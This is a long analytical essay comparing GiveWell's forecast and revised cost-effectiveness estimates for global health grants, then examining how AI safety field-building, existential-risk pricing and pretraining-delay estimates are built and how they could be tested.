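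Evidence Action then ran two simultaneous surveys in the same 69 Kenyan villages in late 2024. Its own staff carried out the usual monitoring while independent surveyors tried to visit every household. Evidence Action concluded that about 566,000 people in Kenya used its dispensers, down from its earlier estimate of 898,000. It had underestimated the number of people with access by 11%, but its estimate of the share of households using chlorine fell from 44% to about 24%.

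The Kenyan surveys could not show whether the fault lay in the method or in how staff applied it, because the two teams differed in both. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action — Chlorine Coverage Surveys* describes a design that could. GiveWell paid two research organisations about $926,000, or 1.4% of the dispenser grant, to survey 160 villages in Uganda and Malawi. Independent surveyors would conduct a census and also repeat Evidence Action's routine monitoring. The method was at fault if the repeated monitoring gave results as high as the charity's, whereas results as low as the census would mean the fault lay in how the charity's staff had applied it.

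GiveWell prepared the lookback it published in September 2025 while those surveys were under way. It cut the monitoring figures by 40% in Kenya and, as a rough guess, by 25% in Uganda and Malawi, where it had no direct evidence of a problem. It lowered the grant's rating from 7x to 5x and its estimate of deaths averted over the whole grant from about 9,000 to 7,600. It also wrote that the programme had gone well so far.

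The independent surveys found only about 30 users for every 100 that the monitoring had reported. The lookback's 25% cut had left 75, so its figure for Uganda and Malawi was still about 2.5 times too high. GiveWell had made a smaller cut for those countries because it lacked evidence from them, although nobody had yet looked and the charity used the same monitoring methods in all three countries. The first Kenyan comparison, which analysts had set aside as hard to interpret, was close to the result for Uganda and Malawi.

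GiveWell estimated that renewing the grant for Uganda and Malawi would rate about 2x. The lookback's 5x included a 25% cut, and replacing that with a 70% cut also gives 2x (5 × 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 2). The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a renewal would not have to pay for new dispensers and offices. In 2022 GiveWell had rated Uganda at 6x to 7x and Malawi at 8x to 9x, so the revision factor was between about a quarter and a third.

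GiveWell and Evidence Action explain the failure somewhat differently. At GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, the programme director Julie Faller said GiveWell was fairly convinced that most of the gap came from staff not following the written protocol. Evidence Action calls the main failure structural, because the people collecting the data were too close to the programme. Both explanations can be true, since staff who want a programme to succeed may be less likely to notice deviations that make its results look better.

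### What the different figures measure

Several figures for the size of the error are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Where | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 33% as many | Kenya, 2019–2021 | People drinking chlorinated water in villages covered by both the study and the charity |
| About 40% fewer | Kenya, late 2024 | People using dispensers, in Evidence Action's best estimate |
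| About 60% lower | Kenya, late 2024 | Chlorine use in the census against routine monitoring, as Crossett described it |
| A third | Uganda and Malawi, 2025 | Share of households using chlorine, among those with access |
| About 70% fewer | Uganda and Malawi, 2025 | People with detectable chlorine in their water |
| Under 2 million instead of 5 million | Uganda and Malawi, 2025 | People using dispensers, according to GiveWell |

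The two Kenyan figures for 2024 come from the same exercise. Evidence Action said its results varied with how it collected the data, which may explain why the figures differ. In Uganda and Malawi, the charity had also overestimated how many people had access to a dispenser. If use among those with access was a third of the reported rate and access was about a tenth lower, the number of users would be about 70% below the original figure.

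It is less clear which countries the 5 million covers. GiveWell's podcast gives it for Uganda and Malawi, but the lookback gives 5.1 million for Kenya, Uganda and Malawi together, based on the charity's routine data. Subtracting roughly 0.9 million for Kenya would leave about 4.2 million, and a 70% cut would reduce that to about 1.3 million. The same cut applied to 5 million would leave 1.5 million. Both results fit GiveWell's "less than 2 million".

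Nobody has fully explained why so few people used the dispensers. About 30% of the dispensers that surveyors sampled were empty, but some families got chlorine even when their dispenser was empty, and others didn't use a full one. Evidence Action thinks the difficulty of changing people's habits was a major cause. Some people also dislike the taste and smell of chlorine.

### The effect on deaths is still uncertain

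The surveys measured chlorine in people's water, not deaths. By the time of the lookback, GiveWell had lowered its pooled estimate from 14% to 12% after removing a comparison group that might have biased one trial. Its best guess was that the programme reduced deaths among young children by about 6%, with the middle half of plausible values between 3% and 10%. Across that range, the lookback's rating varied only from 4x to 6x. The error in the monitoring data had a larger effect, lowering the rating to 2x, and was much easier to measure.

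Averted deaths made up about half of the programme's estimated benefit in 2022. If the true effect on deaths were half as large as GiveWell assumed and nothing else changed, the total benefit would fall by about a quarter.

GiveWell has begun to work on this question. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — Soliciting Expert Forecasts on the Mortality Effect* describes a $200,808 grant to ask experts and skilled forecasters what a hypothetical trial would find. Its *University of California, Berkeley — In-Line Chlorination Research* describes a $2.1 million grant that includes a small trial in Nigeria, partly to learn whether researchers could run a trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths.

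### What happened in each country

| Country | GiveWell | Evidence Action |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Decided in August 2024 not to renew | Closing 56% of its dispensers over 18 months |
| Uganda | Did not renew | Keeping about 9,800 dispensers (55%) and closing the rest over 24 months |
| Malawi | Did not renew | Closing all 16,200 dispensers over 24 months |

GiveWell made its decision on Kenya before the paired survey, and mainly for a different reason. It had rated Kenya at only about 4x from the start, and its funding bar had since risen. In Uganda and Malawi, the new 2x rating was far below the 8x bar that applied at the time.

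Evidence Action judged the programs against its own threshold of $690 per DALY averted, half the average income per person in the countries where it works. The Malawi program cost too much, at $1,061 per DALY averted, while the part of the Uganda program that the charity is keeping met the threshold at $618. About 1.8 million people in that part of Uganda have access to a dispenser, and the charity expects 470,000 of them to use it, averting about 280 child deaths a year. If 11% fewer people than expected used the dispensers and costs stayed the same, the Uganda program would miss the threshold too.

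Dispensers may still be worth funding elsewhere. GiveWell is considering a pilot in northern Nigeria, where far more children die of disease and the benefit per user is therefore larger. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reports that all of its recent water grants include outside surveys.

### How exposed other programmes are

Bed nets are less vulnerable to this kind of error because a surveyor can see whether a net is hanging over a bed. Evidence Action thinks its large non-water programmes are also less vulnerable, since they use outside contractors, government records or several independent sources, but it has hired experts to check them.

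A charity's own data can also make its costs look too low. New Incentives' cost per child is its spending divided by the number of children it enrols, and GiveWell's lookback took that number from the charity's own records. Overcounting would therefore make the programme look cheaper than it is. There is no sign that New Incentives has overcounted, but GiveWell's upward revision depends on the count being right.

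Evidence Action has found signs of the same problem in a second programme, in-line chlorination, which adds chlorine to piped water without anyone having to turn a valve. In Uganda and Malawi, the charity monitored this programme the same way as the dispensers. Preliminary results from the independent surveys again suggest that fewer people use the treated water than the charity had estimated.

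## Estimates that rose or held, and what the whole record adds up to

The vitamin A and dispenser grants achieved far less than GiveWell had forecast, but two other programmes were more than twice as cost-effective as it expected, and a bed-net grant roughly matched its forecast. Together, the revisions roughly indicate whether GiveWell's estimates are biased upward or just noisy.

### Two growing charities that halved their costs

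When GiveWell made its first $17 million grant to New Incentives, the Nigerian vaccination charity, it rated the programme at about 11x in the three states where it began. GiveWell now rates it at about 25x there, mainly because enrolling a child cost half as much as expected.

The revision factor is 2.0 for the cost per child, 1.8 for deaths averted and 2.3 for the overall rating. As Alex Cohen explained at GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, GiveWell counted the children enrolled and extrapolated from an older trial of the programme, so none of these factors comes from a new measurement of deaths. If vaccination now saves fewer lives than GiveWell assumes, the old and new estimates are both too high, and comparing them won't show the error. Cohen said his team was exploring whether it could directly detect an effect on death rates in northern Nigeria.

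Fortify Health aims to reduce anaemia by helping Indian mills add iron, folic acid and vitamin B12 to wheat flour. It worked with seven mills in 2021, when GiveWell gave it $8.2 million. According to GiveWell's *What a Decade of Iron Funding Has Taught Us*, it expanded over the next three years to 125 mills selling on the open market, which produced more than 30 times as much fortified flour. The cost per person was about half what GiveWell had expected, and GiveWell now considers the grant about twice as cost-effective as projected.

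Senanayake (2026), writing from the charity's side in *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash*, gives the exact ratings as 5x when GiveWell made the grant and 12x for July 2022 to June 2025. Over those three years, Fortify Health spent 69% of its budget and reached 28% more people than planned, so each dollar reached about 1.9 times as many people as planned (1.28 ÷ 0.69). The rating rose by a factor of 2.4, which leaves a further factor of about 1.3 to explain.

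Some of that came from GiveWell's model, which now includes fewer deaths among newborns and greater capacity for physical work, two benefits the 2021 version left out. A survey also found that people ate 132 grams of the flour a day, when GiveWell had assumed 191. A tonne of flour therefore reaches about 45% more people, though each of them gets less iron.

If the 28% already reflects this smaller daily amount, Fortify Health would have reached about 12% fewer people than planned under the old assumption. That would fit with Senanayake's admission that the charity missed its production targets in two of the years. It still spent almost a third less than budgeted, but the rise from 5x to 12x overstates how far it outperformed its plan.

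Both charities were expanding quickly, and both ended up spending about half as much per person as expected. GiveWell recalled in 2026 that it had doubted Fortify Health would grow large enough to qualify for funding. A model can easily leave out such savings if the charity learns to work more cheaply as it grows. The large falls in estimated cost-effectiveness, for vitamin A and the dispensers, came from smaller benefits, not higher costs.

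### The benchmark itself was too low

In 2024, GiveWell concluded that cash transfers do three to four times as much good as it had thought, a larger rise than for either New Incentives or Fortify Health. The new estimate covers the whole programme of GiveDirectly, the charity behind the benchmark, rather than the results of a particular grant.

Because GiveWell kept the benchmark at its old value, its multiples now overstate how far other programmes outperform cash transfers. By GiveWell's current estimates, New Incentives, rated at 25x, does about six to eight times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, and a programme rated at 10x does about three times as much.

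The revision did not make cash transfers a funding priority. On the old scale they now score 3x to 4x, below the 6x minimum that GiveWell introduced in May 2026. GiveWell says GiveDirectly's standard programme remains below GiveWell's threshold for projects that raise incomes. It has given GiveDirectly $4.6 million to test three variations that might do better.

### Bed nets in the Congo

GiveWell's 2023 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo turned out about as cost-effective as expected, or perhaps slightly more. GiveWell tested this estimate harder than the others by looking for an effect on deaths instead of carrying over its earlier assumption.

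Net campaigns reach the country's provinces at different times, so children born a few months apart can have very different protection early in life. GiveWell's *Behind the Analysis* describes how its researchers used this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances create comparable groups much as a trial would. A large household survey in 2023 and 2024 had asked women about the births and deaths of their children. The researchers linked each household to the most recent campaign in its province and compared children according to when they were born. GiveWell also describes a comparison of nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets.

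In April 2026 GiveWell reported that the campaigns had reduced children's risk of death by about a quarter. The figures it later published in *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* are weaker. In rural areas with above-median conditions for malaria, mortality before the age of five was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower among children born in the year after a campaign. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 points lower (about a third) to 0.3 points higher (4%). The two results may come from different versions of the analysis.

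GiveWell's model predicts that nets reduce malaria deaths by 28% in the first year. Malaria may cause up to half of all child deaths in these areas, so the model implies that total child deaths should fall by at most 14%. The measured fall of 16% is close to that, but the interval includes effects half or twice as large. If campaigns had no effect, chance would produce a difference this big about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger when all the groups born after a campaign are combined, where the figure is 2%.

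The estimate therefore passed a real but fairly lenient test. GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and plans to submit it for peer review.

GiveWell also paid for interviews in five provinces, focusing on places where campaigns had run into trouble. People described fraud, favouritism and nets used in log rafts. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, thought these problems were about as common as the model already assumed. But in the survey data, the share of children under one who slept under a net fell from more than 80% just after a campaign to about 50% after two years and 20% after three. In response, GiveWell is now funding campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces.

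### Estimates that nothing could test

An estimate can also survive because nobody has a good way to check it. Since 2019 GiveWell has recommended about $120 million for technical assistance, which means paying advisers to help a government run a health programme rather than delivering it directly. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five of these programmes, which had received about $45 million. It concluded, with low confidence, that they had broadly met their aims and that it would fund them again.

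The new ratings are mostly close to the old ones. The malaria vaccine programme in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi went from 12x to 14x, and syphilis testing in Liberia from 14x to 12x. But GiveWell spent only one or two weeks on each programme. It updated the costs and the effect on coverage (the share of people a programme reaches) and left the rest of each model unchanged. For at least four of the five, it had no credible measure of what coverage would have been without the advisers.

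Evidence Action's advisory work on India's iron programme shows how much depends on that missing figure. The government gives schoolchildren weekly iron and folic acid tablets, and the charity helps five states with supplies, training and monitoring. Coverage rose by 34 percentage points over two years in surveys that the charity commissioned, but by 17 points, from 57% to 74%, in the government's own data.

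The government figures also show that coverage rose by 19 points, from 43% to 62%, in the rest of India, where Evidence Action was not advising. Taken at face value, this suggests that the advisers made no difference. GiveWell gives the comparison little weight, because Evidence Action had chosen states with high rates of anaemia and because officials themselves distrusted the government data. Some of the historical figures had changed between 2024 and 2025.

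GiveWell initially rated the iron grant at 12x, then at 8x in a retrospective. A separate GiveWell analysis, done to decide whether to renew the grant, put it at 19x. The two analyses used different assumptions about anaemia and about the advisers' effect on coverage. The revision factor is 0.67 using the retrospective and 1.6 using the renewal analysis, so it is unclear whether the estimate rose or fell.

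GiveWell had also made five forecasts about the iron grant, and all five came true. Two were that surveys would take place, and two concerned GiveWell's own later ratings and funding decisions. The only forecast about children was that coverage would rise by more than 12 points. Coverage also rose by more than that in states without advisers, so this forecast could have come true even if the advisers had achieved nothing.

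The same uncertainty affects deworming in India. Government data show that coverage rose from about 55% to 80% within three years of Evidence Action's arrival. GiveWell would rate the programme at about 25x if it credited the charity with the whole increase, but its best guess is 8x because coverage would probably have risen anyway. GiveWell made no estimate before funding the programme, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 8x.

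GiveWell found a partial comparison for its grant in Tanzania, which paid the charity Results for Development to help the government keep clinics stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The share of public clinics with the drug rose from about half to 90%, while stocks of several other medicines grew more slowly. One comparison product, a pack of zinc and rehydration salts, became scarcer, but the government could replace those packs with sachets, so the contrast may exaggerate the charity's effect. GiveWell raised its rating from 5x to 9x, with the middle half of plausible results between 2x and 13x. That range is wide enough that the researcher Adam Salisbury could reasonably describe the grant at the webinar as about as cost-effective as modelled.

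GiveWell is more confident about the malaria vaccine because it thinks the advisers clearly brought the rollout forward by about a year. The middle half of plausible results runs only from 12x to 16x, but this range covers uncertainty about coverage, not about how many lives the vaccine saves.

GiveWell concluded that detailed cost-effectiveness models deserve less weight for technical assistance, where advisers work through governments. Government priorities change, so a precise sequence of events is likely to be wrong, whereas surveyors can check the steps in a bed-net model afterwards, from delivery to use. For one grant in India, GiveWell had modelled other states adopting a water treatment method in the third year and keeping it for 12 years. It now thinks it should have spent less time on this modelling. It plans to build simpler models that include predictions about coverage, and to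 rely more on a charity's track record and relationship with the government.

### All the revisions in one table

The table lists these revisions alongside the falls for vitamin A and chlorine dispensers. For vitamin A, it uses deaths averted because GiveWell gives the new rating as a range across states. For dispensers, it uses the 2x that followed the independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi instead of the 5x in the earlier lookback.

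| Programme | Old estimate | New estimate | Revision factor | Log10 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivery grants** | | | | | |
| Fortify Health, iron in flour | 5x | 12x | 2.4 | 0.38 | Lower costs, changes to the model |
| New Incentives, vaccination | 11x | 25x | 2.3 | 0.36 | Lower cost per child |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Congo | | About the same | 1.0 | 0 | Effect close to forecast |
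| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers | 7x | 2x | 0.29 | −0.54 | Far fewer users |
| Helen Keller, vitamin A | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.20 | −0.69 | Less deficiency, more children covered anyway |
| **Whole programme** | | | | | |
| GiveDirectly, cash transfers | 1x | 3x to 4x | 3.5 | 0.54 | New review by GiveWell |
| **Technical assistance** | | | | | |
| Pneumonia drug, Tanzania | 5x | 9x | 1.8 | 0.26 | Coverage reassessed |
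| Malaria vaccine, three countries | 12x | 14x | 1.2 | 0.07 | Speed of rollout reassessed |
| Syphilis tests, Liberia | 14x | 12x | 0.86 | −0.07 | Coverage reassessed, higher costs |
| Iron tablets, India | 12x | 8x | 0.67 | −0.18 | Coverage reassessed |
| Deworming, India | None | 8x | | | |

The logs for the five delivery grants add up to about −0.50 and average −0.10, which gives an average revision factor of 10^−0.10, or about 0.80. Ignoring the minus signs, the logs average 0.39, so the typical miss was a factor of 2.5.

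| Revisions included | Average revision factor | Typical miss | Standard deviation (log10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five delivery grants | 0.80 | 2.5 times | 0.50 |
| Delivery grants and cash transfers | 1.02 | 2.6 times | 0.52 |
| Four technical assistance grants | 1.05 | 1.4 times | 0.19 |
| All ten | 1.03 | 2.0 times | 0.40 |

GiveWell's estimates for the technical assistance grants changed least, but GiveWell also had the weakest evidence for revising them. Including those grants makes its forecasts look more accurate. The five delivery grants are a better guide because they were better tested, and on average they did about 20% less good per dollar than GiveWell had expected.

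Five grants are too few to establish a bias of that size. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average revision factor would run from 0.19 to 3.3, so GiveWell's estimates could be anywhere from about five times too high on average to about three times too low. Adding the cash re-evaluation alone moves the average from 0.80 to 1.02.

The choice of figures also affects the results. The calculation could instead use deaths averted for New Incentives (1.8), GiveWell's description of Fortify Health as twice as good (2.0), and the national ratings for vitamin A, which fell from 24x to 9x (0.38). The average for the five delivery grants would then barely change, to 0.83, but the typical miss would shrink noticeably, to a factor of 2.0.

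Weighting by money gives a similar answer. The four delivery grants whose estimates moved total about $95 million, counting only the part of the vitamin A grant that GiveWell reviewed. At GiveWell's original ratings, they would do as much good as $810 million spent at the benchmark rate. At the new ratings, the equivalent is about $680 million, a sixth less. This applies the 2x rating to the entire dispenser grant, though that rating is probably too low for Kenya.

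### How far the average can be trusted

GiveWell picked the grants for its first two lookbacks because enough time had passed, the findings could inform decisions it was about to make, and the grants were large or otherwise important. The technical assistance programmes were the first five it had supported. These grants were not chosen at random, and it is hard to say whether the choices favoured successes or failures.

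A more serious limitation is that GiveWell funded all the grants, so the optimizer's curse alone could push the average below 1. The results are compatible with a strong curse. If a funder picks the best-looking of three equally good options, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the expected revision factor is about 0.38, which is well within the interval for the five delivery grants.

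GiveWell also produced both the old and the new figures, and errors in the inputs they share cancel out when the two are compared, as they would for New Incentives. Only the Congo lookback checked for an effect on deaths in the place and period of the grant. The revision factors therefore probably understate how wrong the original estimates were.

The new figures are also uncertain. The dispensers' rating fell from 5x to 2x after the independent surveys came in, and GiveWell corrected its New Incentives lookback within two weeks of publishing it. Its two analyses of the iron grant differ by a factor of 2.4, about as large as the typical gap between forecast and recheck among the delivery grants. Some of the apparent forecast error may therefore come from the rechecks.

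Hassenfeld said at the webinar that, as far as he knew, systematic comparisons of expected and actual results are extremely rare among grantmakers. Larger records exist for public works. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) compared forecasts with outcomes for a large collection of public investments, such as roads, railways and dams. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower, so both errors had made the projects look better than they were.

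GiveWell's delivery grants match only half of that pattern, because some benefits fell well short but the costs did not overrun. New Incentives and Fortify Health cost about half as much per person as expected, and in its first two years the dispenser programme spent 92% of its projected budget. Technical assistance looks more like public works, since the programmes in Liberia and Tanzania each needed at least $1 million more than planned. The delivery grants may have avoided overruns because GiveWell compares many charities and has little to gain from making any one of them look good, whereas the people who forecast a railway's costs often want the government to build it.

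### Bias or noise

The largest falls were in estimates that stood out or that few people could check. DCP2's deworming estimate and VillageReach's claim of less than $200 per life both became well known because they looked too good, so we can't use them to judge how often estimates are that wrong. They are better evidence that an unusually favourable figure deserves suspicion when no outsider has checked the calculation.

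GiveWell's recent estimates have missed by much less, and in both directions, so it is easier to show that they are noisy than that they are biased. A donor has good reason to treat the next GiveWell estimate as uncertain by a factor of two or three either way, but little reason to cut it by a fixed percentage. A programme estimated at 10x, for example, could easily turn out to be 4x or 25x.

Still, the two largest misses among the delivery grants were falls, by factors of 3.5 and 5, while the largest rise was by a factor of 2.4. Each fall involved an important input that nobody independent had measured when GiveWell made the grant: how many children would get vitamin A anyway, and how many people used the dispensers. GiveWell had published both models in detail, which let outsiders check the arithmetic, but someone still has to measure what a model assumes.

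## How AI safety estimates are built and what could show them wrong

Surveyors could visit households and test their water, which is how GiveWell learned that few people used the chlorine dispensers. Some inputs to AI safety estimates are as easy to check, such as what a programme spent and how many people attended. But nobody knows how to measure how much a year of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and many published estimates do not include that effect.

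### Research years and viewer-minutes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models of field-building, which means drawing people into AI safety research and training them. The models' unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. Roughly:

QARYs = extra researchers × years each spends on safety × ability × relevance of the topic

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies this to events for people already working in machine learning. One was a $65,000 prize competition for detecting trojans, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker has hidden in a model. Its estimated benefit was 26 QARYs, or about 390 per $1 million. Another was a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its estimated benefit was 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million.

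At that rate, the social event produced a year of research for about $35 and was 74 times as cost-effective as the competition. Since $35 is far too little to hire a researcher for a year, the result depends on the event having changed some guests' careers. An estimate this far above the others is also the most susceptible to the optimizer's curse.

Such a change is hard to detect. Suppose 200 people attend a $10,000 event. Without it, 10 of them would have gone into safety research, and with it 12 do. If the two extra researchers each work for ten years, with ordinary ability and on a topic of ordinary relevance, the event produces 20 QARYs, or 2,000 per $1 million. The organisers can count the 12, but the estimate depends on the 2 that the event added. Even a randomised trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to reliably tell a rate of 6% from a rate of 5%.

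The values assigned to ability and relevance are judgments. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* treats a scientist as worth about ten PhD students, partly because the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. One reader found that every ability setting in the public code was equal to one, and asked where the tenfold difference came from. The difference may enter the calculation somewhere else. Anyone with the code can settle the question, whereas GiveWell took months to get the deworming spreadsheet.

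Estimates for AI safety videos, in a form that dates from 2025, use a different unit:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message

Much of the data for the first three inputs comes from YouTube, and the channels' costs can also be measured in principle. The last three inputs are scores that the estimators assign. To help set these scores, the estimators asked roughly 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched or liked best. Everyone named Robert Miles first, which led the estimators to rank his channel highly.

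The scores don't always change a channel's rank. Rational Animations, which spent more than all the other channels combined, ranked eighth with or without them. But if each of the three scores were twice as high as it should be, the result would be eight times too high. Mox, which advertised a paid fellowship for AI safety video makers, leaves the scores out and cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure is easier to check, but it doesn't account for who watches or what they learn.

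Critics of the video estimates objected that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Researchers could survey viewers over time to see whether they changed jobs, donated or contacted a politician, though it would be hard to tell what they would have done without the videos.

### Putting a price on risk

Neither unit measures how much safer the world becomes. The Center for AI Safety's models could in principle convert research years into reductions in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Donors who compare projects by these reductions often use a unit of 0.01 percentage points.

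Published prices for reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points vary widely. In 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much people would pay for such a reduction. Zhang was comfortable with about $100 million and leaned slightly against paying $1 billion. The same year Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a figure of $200 trillion per "world saved" on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, based on spending to prevent pandemics. That works out to $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points.

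The next table shows what these prices imply. It assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive and ignores future generations, so a reduction of 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The last column uses the trojan competition's 390 QARYs per $1 million.

| Price of 0.01 percentage points | Cost per life saved | QARYs the same money would buy |
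|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $125 | 39,000 |
| $1 billion | $1,250 | 390,000 |
| $20 billion | $25,000 | 7.8 million |

Handing out bed nets costs about $5,500 per life saved. Reducing existential risk costs far less than that per life at the lowest price and several times as much at the highest. Zhang's figures are what a funder might be willing to pay, and Cotra's comes from a different field, so neither price is based on observing what AI safety work achieves. To justify spending $100 million on competitions like the one for trojans, a donor would have to believe that 39,000 QARYs lower existential risk by at least 0.01 percentage points, but nobody has measured whether they do.

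*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the missing step directly, using an AI company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

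These are reductions of 24 and 11 percentage points, so the estimated benefit more than doubles depending on the starting risk assumed. But Gan's main question was whether customers or capabilities research should give up the computing power, and the threshold for that choice did not change with the starting risk. The model can therefore be useful for comparing policies even if its figures for catastrophe are far off. Readers can run it in a browser and try other inputs, but that won't show which inputs are right.

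### Why a six-week delay counted as two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thought this slightly too low.

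The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay applies only to pretraining. Researchers can still use existing models to write code and run experiments, and can improve those models with reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers and successful actions.

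Training after pretraining can add a great deal to a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this training does not affect pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

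The lab can also recover some of the lost time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies stop training stronger models but keep inventing better training methods, they can catch up quickly once the limit ends. They were discussing a cap on how well models may predict text, but the same could happen after a six-week wait, because the model that Anthropic starts training in January can use whatever its researchers learned during the wait.

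The company may lose little progress during the delay. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster, and the delay leaves researchers without it for an extra 42 days. They lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress at the current speed. This example uses 6% to match the published result, and the figure is not an input from the AI Futures Project. If the new model would instead double the speed of research, they would lose 42 days of progress at the current speed, half of what they could have made with the model. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the next model speeds up research, and on how much of the loss better methods can recover.

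A shorter delay can matter more if it applies to every model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones, and said Anthropic would try 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these rules in the AI Futures Project's model. They found that the effects were relatively modest, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimated the effect of a stricter policy that would limit the share of computing power used for capabilities research.

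| Policy | Estimated delay | What is delayed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
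| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Rapid acceleration as AI improves AI | Larsen and Dean |

The two sets of results for the 14-day wait look consistent, but they come from the same group's modelling and concern different milestones. Their agreement makes a mistake in running the model less likely, though it is little evidence that the model describes AI research correctly.

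Events are unlikely to test the 2-to-3-day estimate either. Nobody can observe when Anthropic would have reached a given capability without the delay, and an effect of a few days would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the timing of research and model releases.

One part of the counterfactual is easier to check. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway, in which case the announcement postponed nothing. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a deception. Internal schedules from before the decision could also settle the question, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'.

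The estimate also covers only part of what the delay might achieve. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended, and to protect the model from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. If their work makes the next model safer, a count of days would not include that benefit. A donor or company that treated the 2-to-3-day figure as the whole benefit would repeat the kind of omission William MacAskill saw in estimates of lives saved per dollar.

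### Thorstad's corrections

Estimates of the value of reducing existential risk often count the lives of future generations. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that well-known examples of such calculations contain three mistakes, all of which make the benefit too large.

One of his examples comes from another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, who supposed in 2013 that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives 100 years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth at least 10^16 × 10^−8 = 100 million lives.

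Thorstad's first correction is that "existential risk" in this calculation has to mean cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or 10 million centuries. To gain 10^16 lives with an extra probability of 10^−8, humanity must become that much more likely to survive all of them. Even a reduction that small in cumulative risk can require an enormous cut in the risk per century. If each century carries a 20% risk, the chance of surviving them all is 0.8^10,000,000, a decimal with more than 960,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Raising that chance to even 10^−8 means cutting the average risk per century to about 1.8 in a million and keeping it there for a billion years.

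A real project is more likely to reduce risk for a few decades, or perhaps for this century. Its value then depends on the risks that remain afterwards, which Thorstad says many calculations ignore. If the risk in each later century is r, the expected length of the future for a humanity that survives this century, counting this century too, is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r centuries

The formula assumes no end date, so the second row of the table below also includes Bostrom's limit of 10 million centuries. The table uses his figures of a billion people and a 10^−8 reduction, but applies the reduction to this century only.

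| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future | Value of the reduction, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million centuries | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 million centuries | About 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5 centuries | 50 |

If the risk is 20% in every later century, the benefit is 2 million times smaller than Bostrom's figure. That risk is only slightly higher than Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for this century. Thorstad's argument is therefore a problem for people who think existential risk is high and will stay high, because greater risk in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one.

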